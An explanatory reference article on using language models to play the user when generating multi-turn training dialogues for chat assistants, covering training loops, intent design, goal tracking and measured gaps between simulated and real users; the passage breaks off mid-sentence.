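# Using language models to play the user when generating training dialogues

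## What simulated users are and how their dialogues train an assistant

A simulated user is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulated users to produce conversations in bulk. The simulated user makes a request, an assistant model answers, the simulated user replies, and the transcript becomes training material. The idea comes from research on spoken dialogue systems in the 2000s. By 2025, several companies had described the method in their technical reports as a routine step in building a chat model.

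A chat model begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. NVIDIA trained the base model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on 25 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it receives, which may not help the user, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. NVIDIA used supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce given replies in given contexts), then reinforcement learning (training on scores) with tasks whose answers a program can check, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, then another round of checkable tasks.

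Post-training needs multi-turn conversations because people seldom put a whole request in one message. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes users who reveal what they want gradually and put little effort into each turn, since typing is work. An assistant trained only on single questions with complete answers gets no practice asking for a missing detail or revising a plan when the user changes a requirement halfway through. The Korean company Upstage gives much the same reason in its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) for generating conversations in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece.

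### The basic loop

The developer starts with an intent, a short description of what the simulated user wants, such as to exchange a shirt for a larger size, or to get a refund if the larger size is out of stock. The simulator receives this intent along with instructions to act as a customer, and writes an opening message. The assistant receives the message but not the intent. It replies, perhaps after looking up the order with a software tool. The simulator then receives the conversation so far, along with the intent, and writes the next message. This repeats until the simulator produces a stop marker or the conversation reaches a length limit.

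*CoVe* (2026), a method for training tool-using assistants, includes a prompt of this kind for a shop's after-sales service. The prompt instructs the model to describe its needs vaguely at first, add details gradually and write colloquially. Once the agent has done everything, the model should thank it, decline further help and append the stop marker.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, define the simulator's job as drawing the next message from a probability distribution:

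$$u_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation up to that point, and $\Psi$ is whatever private context the simulator has, such as a persona, background knowledge or, in the shirt example, the intent. The assistant's reply $v_t$ depends on $C_{t-1}$ and $u_t$ but not on $\Psi$. Most of the conversation's value as practice comes from hiding $\Psi$ from the assistant, because an assistant that could read it would never need to ask a question.

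The simulated user is usually a prompted simulator, an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user. Naous and colleagues call this the predominant approach in earlier work. An assistant model is trained to write the assistant's side, so the software in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) swaps the role labels before each simulator call. It also removes the assistant's private reasoning and the raw tool results from the simulator's input. The alternative is a human-trained simulator, a model fine-tuned on messages that real people wrote. Naous and colleagues built one because they found that prompted assistants imitate people poorly.

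### How the dialogues enter training

For supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects finished dialogues and trains the assistant to reproduce the replies in them. If a dialogue has $T$ turns, the training process adjusts the assistant's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(v_t \mid C_{t-1}, u_t)$$

The sum covers only the assistant's replies. The user's messages are to the right of the bar because they are context that the model reads but does not have to predict. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* follows this rule in its initial fine-tuning by masking both user and tool tokens. Meituan, the Chinese company behind the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), also excludes low-quality turns, such as failed tool calls, from the loss, but leaves them in the transcript so that later replies still make sense.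 The simulated user still matters under masking because every reply the assistant learns is a response to something the simulator wrote.

Preference learning needs pairs of replies. The developer takes a conversation up to some user message, obtains two candidate replies, and has a person or a judge model pick the better one. The simulated user's contribution is the conversation leading up to the choice. It can also continue the conversation from each candidate, so that the judge compares where the two replies lead. The usual mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Ni and colleagues identify as a continuing influence on both reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization. It gives each reply a score $r$ and sets the probability that reply $a$ beats reply $b$ at

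$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate reward model to the recorded choices, then trains the assistant to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

In reinforcement learning with a live simulated user, the assistant being trained holds the conversation itself instead of learning from an existing transcript. A program or judge model scores the conversation, and the update makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 1,580 recorded tool-use dialogues. It then trained them this way on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, a test in which an assistant serves a simulated customer using software tools.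 DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the customer, and its weights stayed frozen so that only the assistant changed.

For the smaller model, each batch held 16 tasks, with eight separate conversations per task so that their scores could be compared. In the common form of this method, conversation $i$ with score $R_i$ receives the credit $(R_i - \bar{R})/s$, where $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores within its group of eight. A conversation therefore receives positive credit only if it scores above the average for its task.

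The assistant can be scored during the conversation as well as at the end. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) rewards the assistant at every turn and tests two sources for the reward, an outside judge model and the simulator itself, which produces a rating along with its message. Experiments with UserRL, a 2025 framework with practice environments for tasks such as travel planning and persuasion, covered rewards for single turns and for whole conversations. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), UserRL also needed supervised fine-tuning first to keep training from collapsing early.

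The simulator has a larger role in the live setting than in supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model has often written the replies, and the developer can discard a bad dialogue before the assistant trains on it. In the live setting, the simulator responds to whatever the half-trained assistant writes, including its mistakes, and these responses affect which habits earn a high score.

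### Why simulate, and what real conversations offer

The most obvious reason to simulate users is the number of conversations that training requires. Each training step in the set-up above uses 16 tasks with eight conversations per task, or 128 conversations. The researchers report results from step 120, which would take about 15,000 conversations if each step used one batch. Human volunteers would have had to make the same request eight times and answer promptly each time.

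Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) adds that cost, complexity, privacy and access make real-world environments, which include tools as well as users, hard to build at scale. Simulators can also spare real users an assistant's early mistakes. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes practice with simulators as a way to improve an assistant before real people use it. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) proposes simulating customer-service dialogues partly to help launch services that have no conversation records of their own.

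Real conversations are plentiful for general chat. WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT, has 478,498 conversations in English, from users in 192 countries. Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates and kept 384,336 of them. The messages contain real requests in the users' own words, with typing errors and omissions left in, which a simulator can only imitate. Real data is much scarcer for some kinds of work. Meituan's engineers found ample real material for mathematics and coding, but say that good real-world records of assistants searching or using tools are largely unavailable.

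Logs have another limitation that more data would not fix. Each follow-up message in WildChat responds to what ChatGPT wrote at the time. If the assistant being trained gives a different answer, the person's next message may no longer fit, and nobody can find out what that person would have written instead. Some developers therefore combine logs with simulated users. For its general chat data, NVIDIA used a language model to generate new replies to prompts from WildChat and LMSYS, a similar collection, and then had the same model play the user to continue the conversation.

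### From rule-based simulators to UltraChat

Simulated users are older than large language models. Researchers in spoken dialogue wanted to train systems by trial and error, so they needed something to talk to a system while it still performed badly. Jost Schatzmann and colleagues published an agenda-based simulator for this purpose in 2007, and Schatzmann and Steve Young published a fuller model in 2009. An agenda-based simulator has a goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the centre and getting its phone number, and a stack of things still to communicate. Rules add and remove items as the system responds. The output is more a coded act ("inform: price = cheap") than a sentence, and the rules work only in the domain they were written for. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for user simulation, describes itself as agenda-driven and cites both papers.

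Language models removed most of the work of building a user simulator for each domain. Ni and colleagues note that earlier simulators for recommender systems required large amounts of user data and suited only one form of recommendation. A developer can now simulate a user for almost any subject by writing a paragraph of instructions.

The best-known early result was UltraChat, a dataset that Ding, Chen and colleagues built without any human queries and described in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023). According to the paper's comparison table, an earlier dataset, Baize, also simulated users, but it had about 210,000 dialogues, while UltraChat had 1,468,352, averaging 3.8 turns each. Five of the eight datasets in the table consisted of single exchanges.

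Ding and colleagues used two separate ChatGPT connections, one as user and one as assistant, because they judged that dialogues written entirely by one model were satisfactory but uninformative. They put most of their effort into the opening messages, because the opening fixes the topic. For questions about the world, they had ChatGPT list 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions per subtopic and ten more modelled on each of those questions. They added questions about the 10,000 things from the Wikidata database that appear most often in Wikipedia. In other openings, the user asked for a piece of writing or for help with a text taken from the web.

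When the user model received only the dialogue history, it tended to take on the assistant's role, which Ding and colleagues called "role exchange". To prevent this, they added prompts that assigned the model various user personalities and, for writing tasks, reminded it of the conversation's purpose. After generation, they also filtered out excessive politeness, removing the user's "Thank you" and the assistant's "You're welcome", to make the user's side more realistic. Newer simulators still have both problems.

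A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on UltraChat, with the loss computed only on the assistant's replies, scored 9.02 out of 10 on more than 300 questions. Vicuna, the strongest open model it was compared with, scored 8.96. This is weak evidence that UltraChat was better training data, because the gap is a small fraction of the spread in either model's scores and the judge, ChatGPT, had also written the UltraChat dialogues.

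### Current use by developers

Moonshot AI's pipeline for Kimi K2 starts with more than 3,000 real software tools and over 20,000 invented ones. It creates thousands of assistants with different sets of tools and gives each assistant tasks with written success criteria. Language models play users with distinct communication styles, another simulator returns the results of tool calls, and a judge model keeps only the dialogues that meet the criteria. The pipeline produces tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot's engineers acknowledge that simulation has limited fidelity. They add real environments that execute code where authenticity matters most, but the users are still simulated.

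To generate tool-use data for Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA uses language models to simulate the user, the assistant and the tools. A judge discards a dialogue if any of the three, including the user, acts against its own goals. In a separate dataset, meant to teach the assistant to follow precise instructions, NVIDIA gives each simulated user a persona from a prepared collection and a formatting or wording constraint to impose.

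Upstage reports generating 177,375 samples from user-oriented simulation, totaling about 3 billion tokens and averaging 3.16 turns per conversation. It also says that an assistant trained on simulated data alone, with no dedicated reinforcement learning, scored 60 points on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The customers in that test are also simulated, so the score indicates that the assistant learned to serve simulated customers, but not whether it can serve real ones.

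*K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model unrelated to Kimi's, uses a simulated user who already knows the answer. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, plays both a student solving a mathematics problem and a teacher who has the reference solution and may give hints but must not reveal it. With the teacher as user and the student as assistant, the dialogues train the assistant to keep working through feedback. The developers also swap the roles, so that the assistant, now the teacher, learns to criticise the user's work and to refuse when the user asks outright for the solution. They took only the opening questions from UltraChat, not the simulated follow-ups.

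The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how Meituan deliberately varies the simulated user's behaviour. A component generates user profiles and sets each one's conversational style, willingness to communicate and pattern of revealing information. Meituan says it does this to make the simulated users more like real ones and the tasks harder. For Meituan's later reasoning model, software first picked a valid sequence of tool calls, then wrote instructions for a simulated user whose request would require that sequence. It checked each resulting dialogue by running the code and inspecting the final state of the database.

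## Setting up a simulated user, step by step

### How much detail the intent needs

A developer can give the simulator no intent, a general aim or a full specification. Naous and colleagues tried all three in early experiments. Without an intent, they could not direct the simulator towards a task. With a full specification, the simulator repeated the specification, so using it was little better than sending that text straight to the assistant. They settled on a one-sentence aim, such as getting recommendations for places to see in Algeria, and left the wording and details to the simulator.

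To produce such intents in bulk, Naous and colleagues gave GPT-4o each WildChat conversation and asked it to summarize the user's aim without specifics. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did the same with Qwen3-32B. Each intent therefore reflects something a real person wanted, but because the summary is based on the whole conversation, it can include aims the person didn't have at the start. In one example that Naous and colleagues showed GPT-4o, a person asks whether an allergy drug causes weight gain and only later asks about cutting out sugar. The summary covers both drugs and weight-loss strategies, so a simulated user would start with both in mind.

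Models prompted to play the user copy wording from the intent they are given, even when it states only a general aim. Naous and colleagues measured how much the wording of the user's messages overlapped with the intent, ignoring common words such as "the". The overlap was 1.7% for real people, 7.7% for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

When a program has to check the outcome, the intent needs to be more than a general aim. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) give a τ-bench task in which a customer changes a flight from Atlanta to Philadelphia. The intent includes the customer's user ID, the new day, the kind of ticket and how to pay any refund. Without the new day, no assistant could finish the task. Intents for such tasks are therefore detailed, and the developer needs another way to keep the simulated user from copying them. When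 Naous and colleagues simulated coding and mathematics problems from full specifications, they discarded any user message over 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem. They also discarded messages that repeated the intent or an earlier message word for word.

### Who writes the opening message

Suh and colleagues compared three prompted simulators. In the simplest, a model writes every user message. In the second, the model continues from the opening of a real WildChat conversation. The third also starts from a real opening but adds a randomly chosen persona.

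The main argument for using real openings is that they are more varied. Naous and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was across 2,000 openings, and real people scored 94 out of 100 while GPT-4o scored 74. A real opening also fits its intent, since both come from the same conversation.

Using real opening messages requires logs from the right kind of service, and the logs need cleaning. Many WildChat users pasted in the same popular prompts, so Suh and colleagues removed every conversation whose opening contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the collection. This reduced 474,405 English conversations to 301,396. In a later, larger release of WildChat, the same filter removed about three-quarters of the English conversations.

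Opening with a real user's message does not make the simulated messages that follow more realistic. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from later points in real conversations and simulating only a few more turns, so that the simulator's errors have less time to build up. But a clarifying question may take several turns to prove useful, so an assistant trained only on short continuations may never learn to ask one.

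### Persona and style

By default, Suh and colleagues prompt the simulator to make little effort, start with vague requests and occasionally make mistakes. Their alternative personas include an impatient user who answers clarifying questions with "just guess", a careless typist who makes errors in about one word in five, and a user who asks side questions that the assistant cannot answer. Both real openings and personas improved the trained assistant, though less than a human-trained simulator did.

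For reinforcement learning, Suh and colleagues gave every conversation in a comparison group the same persona. If one conversation had an impatient user and another an easygoing one, differences in their scores would partly reflect the users.

Prompted simulators follow instructions about style less reliably than instructions about the task. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, using τ-bench's shop tasks. Llama-3.3-70B completed or properly attempted 99.6% of its task objectives but followed only 46.1% of its behavioural rules, such as revealing little about oneself. The measure is strict, since a single lapse counts as breaking the rule for the whole conversation. The judge model also agreed with human annotators less often on these rules (73%) than on any other part of the goal. Even so, a developer cannot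 assume that a persona in the prompt will appear in the dialogue.

Shim and colleagues control some of the simulated user's behaviour outside the prompt. Their impatient customer can lose patience when the assistant reports a failure, or when the customer has supplied everything and still has no result. The chance of an outburst rises each time. The customer's mood therefore depends on the assistant's performance, which gives the assistant something to learn from.

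### What only the simulated user knows

Mehri and colleagues divide a simulated user's private information into five parts. The profile contains facts about the person, including mood, and the policy contains rules of behaviour. The other three parts are objectives (book a flight), requirements (with one checked bag) and preferences (an aisle seat, but a window seat will do).

The profile should also include what the user does not know. Mehri and colleagues describe a failure in which the simulator was given an intent where the customer did not have their credit card details. When the booking required a card, the simulator made one up. An assistant trained on that dialogue would get no practice with a customer who cannot pay immediately.

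A simulator can also reason privately before it writes each message. In Suh and colleagues' prompted set-ups, it first summarises what the assistant has offered, then reasons about what to say next, then writes the message. The assistant receives only the message. The judge models that score the conversation also receive the simulated user's intent, so they can assess whether the assistant met the user's underlying need as well as the literal request.

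### How the conversation ends

*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) prompts the simulator to output its stop marker when the conversation reaches a natural conclusion or the goal is met. Suh and colleagues also let the user stop after deciding that the assistant cannot help. Without that option, a user whose assistant is failing has to continue until the length limit, and the data contains no users who give up.

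Prompted simulators seldom use the marker to end a conversation where a person would have. Naous and colleagues tested this on PRISM, another collection of real conversations, using the F1 score, which is high only if a simulator stops where the person did and nowhere else. Their simulator, trained on human conversations, scored 63.5 out of 100, compared with 15.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini scored low because it rarely stopped, though it was usually right when it did.

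With a prompted simulator, the limit on exchanges may determine where many conversations end. Suh and colleagues set it at five, which covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Mehri and colleagues allowed ten for service tasks, where a customer may have several things to arrange.

### One model or two

Using one model as both the user and the assistant is convenient, and NVIDIA and the developers of K2-V2 did so for some of their data. However, the model may phrase requests in exactly the way that is easiest for it to interpret. Suh and colleagues used related but separate models, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the user and smaller Qwen2.5 models as the assistants.

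There is little direct evidence on how much the choice of user model matters. In Naous and colleagues' coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o as the assistant solved 74.6% of tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 73.2% when GPT-4o-mini did. The difference is small, but the two models are closely related, so an unrelated model might give a different result. The F1 scores for ending conversations show that the stronger assistant is not always the better user.

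### Keeping the simulated user on its goal

Mehri and colleagues reviewed roughly 50 conversations by two small prompted simulators and sorted the failures by type. In 33% of the failures, the simulator mixed up parts of its goal, for example by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In 23% it contradicted its instructions, in 21% it stopped too early or never stopped, in 12% it ran out of turns, and in 11% it focused on one part of the goal and neglected the rest.

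The usual remedy starts with a language model splitting the goal into pieces. Shim and colleagues split the flight change into five, including the user ID, the route and the new day. The tracker in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) is coarser, with one entry for each objective, such as booking or cancelling. Smaller pieces make it possible to detect a missing date, but they also require more judgements from the tracker, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

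After each turn, the tracker updates the status of every piece. It can record what the user has said or achieved. The simulator in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) kept a list of ones and zeros and set an entry to zero once the user had mentioned it. Shim and colleagues also track what the user has said. Mehri and colleagues track outcomes, and they use a separate "attempted" status when the user did enough but the assistant or the shop's system prevented completion. Their simulator sees the updated list before it writes its next message.

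The effect of tracking varies by model. In Mehri and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average success on the airline tasks from 81.8% to 87.2%, but lowered Gemma-3-27B's from 83.0% to 73.9% on a set of travel and restaurant bookings. *ARGUS* retested the method on shop tasks, using its own measure of user behaviour, and found that tracking did worse than a plain prompt for four of six models.

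*ARGUS* argues that having a model rewrite the whole list as free text invites errors. Its simulator uses a stack, as older agenda-based simulators did, but a language model chooses whether to add an item, remove the top one, edit one or leave the stack unchanged. A separate step writes the message. If a shop asks for an email address in the middle of an exchange, that request goes on top of the stack, and the exchange becomes active again once the customer has answered. On the shop tasks, violations of the user's constraints fell from 44.8% of dialogues with a plain prompt to 21.7% with the stack, and incomplete goals fell from 18.5% to 10.6%. On simpler booking tasks, the stack did slightly worse than a plain prompt for three of the six models. It also needs goals that divide into definite tasks, so it may not suit open-ended chat.

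The simulated user's decision to end the conversation needs a separate check. If Shim and colleagues' simulator tries to stop before giving all its information, another module adds what is missing to its message. If the user has said everything but the assistant still has work to do, a verifier deletes the stop marker. Their example is a customer who confirms a booking and stops in the same message, before the assistant can make the booking.

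With these checks in place, 37 of 1,230 dialogues (3.0%) failed a final test of whether the user had conveyed every piece. In 18 of the 37, the test was wrong, for instance by not matching "Wi-Fi" with "internet". In the other 19, the simulator left out something that did not fit the conversation, such as a fallback plan it never needed or a remark about getting into gaming. A real customer would probably have left these out too, but Shim and colleagues reran the dialogues until every piece appeared. This hardly matters when it affects only 3% of dialogues, but with longer intents the same rule would favour users who say everything.

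Task success is a poor substitute for these checks. *ARGUS* found that, with the five simulators it used for comparison, the simulated user made errors in between 48% and 61% of successful dialogues. Many of these errors made the assistant's job easier, because the user gave information too early or conceded when the assistant struggled.

### From intent to transcript: an example

The following dialogue was invented for this reference. The simulator receives this intent: "You bought a linen shirt in medium and it is too tight. You want to exchange it for a large. If there is no large, you want your money back on your card, not store credit. Your email address is dana@example.com. You are busy and write short messages." The shop's rules, which the assistant can look up, allow card refunds.

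In **turn 1**, the simulated user writes: "Hello! I recently purchased a linen shirt in medium, and unfortunately it is too tight. I would like to exchange it for a large. If that is unavailable, I would prefer a refund to my card rather than store credit. My email address is dana@example.com. Thank you so much for your help!" *The defect is that the message says too much, too clearly and too politely.* A busy customer might have written "shirt too small, can i swap it". The assistant finds the order and says that the large is out of stock and that it is not sure how returns work for linen.

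**Turn 2.** The simulated user replies, "No problem! Linen items can be returned within 30 days. Would you like me to walk you through the steps?" It has mistakenly taken the assistant's role and invented a shop policy. The assistant thanks it, then wrongly claims that card refunds are impossible and offers store credit.

**Turn 3.** The simulated user says, "That sounds perfect, store credit works great for me!" The assistant asks for confirmation before it issues the credit. The user's turn is defective because the user agrees at once to something its intent rules out. Mehri and colleagues illustrate their paper with the same mistake.

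In turn 4, the simulated user writes "Yes, please go ahead. You have been amazing!" and adds the stop marker in the same message, so the assistant never issues the credit.

Shim and colleagues' verifier should delete that stop marker. Their tracker would find nothing missing, because the user had said everything in the first message. A tracker like Mehri and colleagues' should record two broken instructions, because the user wrote a long opening and accepted store credit. Neither tracker has an entry for the error in the second turn, where the simulated customer starts talking like the service agent.

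## Simulated users say too much, too clearly and too politely

The simulated customer with the tight linen shirt put the problem, the fallback, the refund method and an email address into one polite opening message. To measure how much this differs from what people write, researchers need people and simulators to do the same tasks with the same assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest such comparison.

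### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues used 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. They recruited 451 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them the task instructions that a simulator normally receives. Three people attempted each task, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, so differences between the human and simulated conversations should come from the user's side.

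Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o used "please", "thanks", "sorry" or a similar expression in 49.0% of its messages, and people did in 15.3% of theirs. In one task, the customer returns an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence, added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for handling the return. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant took eight, partly because the agent at first failed to find the account.

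Simulated users also give more information early. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, while people put 32% of theirs there. Some of that gap may arise because two messages make up a larger share of a shorter conversation. Counting the identifiers in each message, such as order numbers and email addresses, is a more direct measure. People gave 2.6 per message and UserLM-8b gave 4.8. UserLM-8b is the human-trained simulator that Naous and colleagues built, so assistant training cannot be the only cause of overloaded messages.

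Simulated users are too clear mainly in the facts they give, less so in their tone. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the rate for people, often when its instructions gave no reason for it. In one task, exchanging a luggage set, the simulated customer wondered whether it was cursed with bad luck and said it was crossing its fingers that the next email address would work. The human participant with the same task asked whether the exchange was possible, then typed a name and postcode.

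The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% of tasks with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the agent rarely has to deal with missing information or an impatient customer.

### How well the differences hold up

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found a politeness gap. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of the simulated user's messages and 19.9% of people's. Message length hardly differed, at 13.4 words for the simulated user and about 12.5 for American participants. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), by contrast, the basic simulator averaged 54.6 words per message and people averaged 9.2.

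The human averages in these two works are similar, but the simulated ones differ by a factor of four, so wordiness seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues also gave every user the same short opening sentence, which may have replaced the message where a simulator would have said the most. Averages can also hide how much message length varies, because a person who alternates between two-word answers and long explanations can have the same average as a simulator whose messages are all medium-length.

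The largest weakness in Zhou and colleagues' comparison is that the participants were acting, with no flight to change and no money at stake. This could have made them less annoyed than real customers, or more careless with details they had just read off a screen. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations, partly to check that participants had made a reasonable effort at the task, and kept only those that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one researcher had accepted. The human sample may therefore lack some half-hearted users, in which case the real gap is wider than the reported one.

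The other limits are narrower. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. They talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues later paired five simulators with Gemini-3.1-Pro and found much the same ranking, but they did not repeat the test with people. Their measures mostly count words and patterns, so "please just fix it" counts as polite. As a cross-check, they ran a separate formality classifier, which labelled 70% of a simulator's messages formal and 52% of people's.

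Simulated users also differ from people with problems of their own. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real users wrote more directly and showed more emotion about failed services and late deliveries, while simulated messages contained more politeness, hedging and face-saving. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators explained why they had judged simulated customers to be non-human. They cited information overload at rates between 78.2% and 87.2% for Gemini and Doubao models. They also noted the lack of typing errors, fillers and unfinished sentences, which occur in real customer-service conversations.

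### Simulated users give generous ratings

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues' participants rated the agent, and language models filled in the same survey. The researchers examined GPT-5.1 closely because its agreement with people was near the average for the models. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 1.11 points on average, which is more than half the length of the scale ("no", "partially", "yes"). Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher, on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points.

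This matters for training when the simulated user's rating serves as the reward. Rating every conversation one point too high would do little harm in the common form of reinforcement learning described earlier, because each conversation's credit would stay the same. Training suffers if a simulator gives good and bad conversations nearly the same rating, and differences between average ratings can't show how often that happens.

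Replacing the ratings with τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final state of the database with the expected one, introduces other errors. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. People may be mistaken in some of these cases, since a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item. In others, the agent refused a request that the rules did not allow, and the check cannot distinguish this refusal from a completed task.

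### Coding and maths conversations

A customer-service task mostly requires the user to state facts and approve actions. Naous and colleagues studied conversations in which the user must explain a whole problem. They took 65 maths word problems and short Python programming tasks from an existing collection, Lost in Conversation, which divides each task into three to eight pieces of information. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and UserLM-8b each played the user ten times per task, always with GPT-4o as the assistant. Another model, o3, then marked which pieces each message revealed.

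| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that repeat a required piece | 31.8% | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Conversations that omit an optional piece (coding only) | 10.9% | 14.6% | 37.7% |
| Conversations that add a new demand | 9.5% | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Shortest to longest conversation for a task, in turns (average) | 3.7–5.7 | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |
| Assistant's success | 73.2% | 74.6% | 57.4% |

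When GPT-4o played the user, it went through its instructions once, added almost nothing and took about the same number of turns each time. UserLM-8b repeated requirements, skipped optional ones and made up its own. About a third of its additions were example test cases, and others set a name for the function or banned a built-in command. Ten conversations about one task therefore gave the assistant more varied practice with UserLM-8b than with GPT-4o.

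Naous and colleagues describe 57.4% as a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance than 74.6%. Most of the difference comes from the maths problems, where success dropped from 85% to 46%, while in coding it dropped from 70% to 63%. Every piece of a maths problem was necessary for the answer, so no assistant could reliably solve one if the user left a piece out. GPT-4o as the user revealed 97.1% of the pieces, while UserLM-8b revealed 76.5%. In coding, the two simulators revealed similar amounts (79.1% and 76.6%), and the assistant's results were also much closer.

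The set-up may have caused some of these omissions. Only UserLM-8b had a 25-word limit on messages and a ban on ending the conversation. The researchers added these controls because the small model's unfiltered output was not good enough for the experiment. The invented demands could also lower the score if an assistant followed them and then failed tests written for the original task. No people attempted these 65 tasks, so nobody knows whether real users would omit a quarter of a maths problem or add demands in 43.8% of conversations.

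### Why a lower score does not prove realism

An assistant can score badly because the simulated user behaves like a real person, or because it is confused, forgets the task or asks for something impossible, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Zhou and colleagues found that the assistant succeeded less often with the four specialised simulators they tested, including UserLM-8b, than with people. They blamed the simulators' weak grasp of complicated instructions.

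Realistic users do not always make tasks harder. Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the tasks where it had never succeeded before, and with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded three times in five. Chance explains part of the improvement from zero, because five failures in a row are probably partly bad luck, and GPT-4o will tend to do better on another try. With only three tasks at each level, the size of the remaining effect is uncertain.

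Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than those with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people, but 40.0% of those with simulated users. The experiment itself may have caused some of the participants' difficulties, because real customers misunderstand things too but don't have to remember a stranger's shopping instructions.

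In another test, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite expressions no more than once or twice per conversation, and the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. This brought the agent's results with the simulator closer to its results with Indian and Kenyan participants and with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from its results with Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. The drop in the overall success rate does not reveal this difference between groups.

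*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how well simulated users of search systems passed for people with a classifier and how correctly they ranked the systems. The result concerns testing search systems, but a developer choosing a simulator for training faces a similar problem, because natural wording does not guarantee that the simulated user will have the right goals, or withhold and reject the right things.

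### Why assistant training produces these habits

Developers train assistants to give exhaustive, well-organised replies without ambiguity or grammatical errors, but users don't usually write that way. Zhou and colleagues refer to the principle of least collaborative effort, the idea that people in conversation do no more work than they need to understand each other. For example, a customer might type "too small" and wait to see whether that is enough. Typing takes a simulator no effort, and its prompt already contains the whole intent, including the order number that a customer might have to look up.

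Naous and colleagues have fairly direct evidence that earlier assistant training matters. They trained two versions of their simulator on the same human conversations, one starting from a base model and the other from a model already trained as an assistant. The assistant-based version copied more of its intent, with an overlap of 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for the base-model version and 1.7% for people. Its messages also scored as less natural on Pangram, software that detects machine-written text. The average confidence that a person had written the message was 57% for the assistant-based version, 80% for the base-model version and 90% for real messages.

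For prompted simulators, the figure was never above about 3%. Their prompt described users who make typing errors, dislike typing and reveal information over several turns. Instructions like these have to override habits that the model learned from a great deal of training, and in this test they mostly failed to.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the conflict inside a model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real dialogues twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. At the start of each reflection they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They then averaged the difference:

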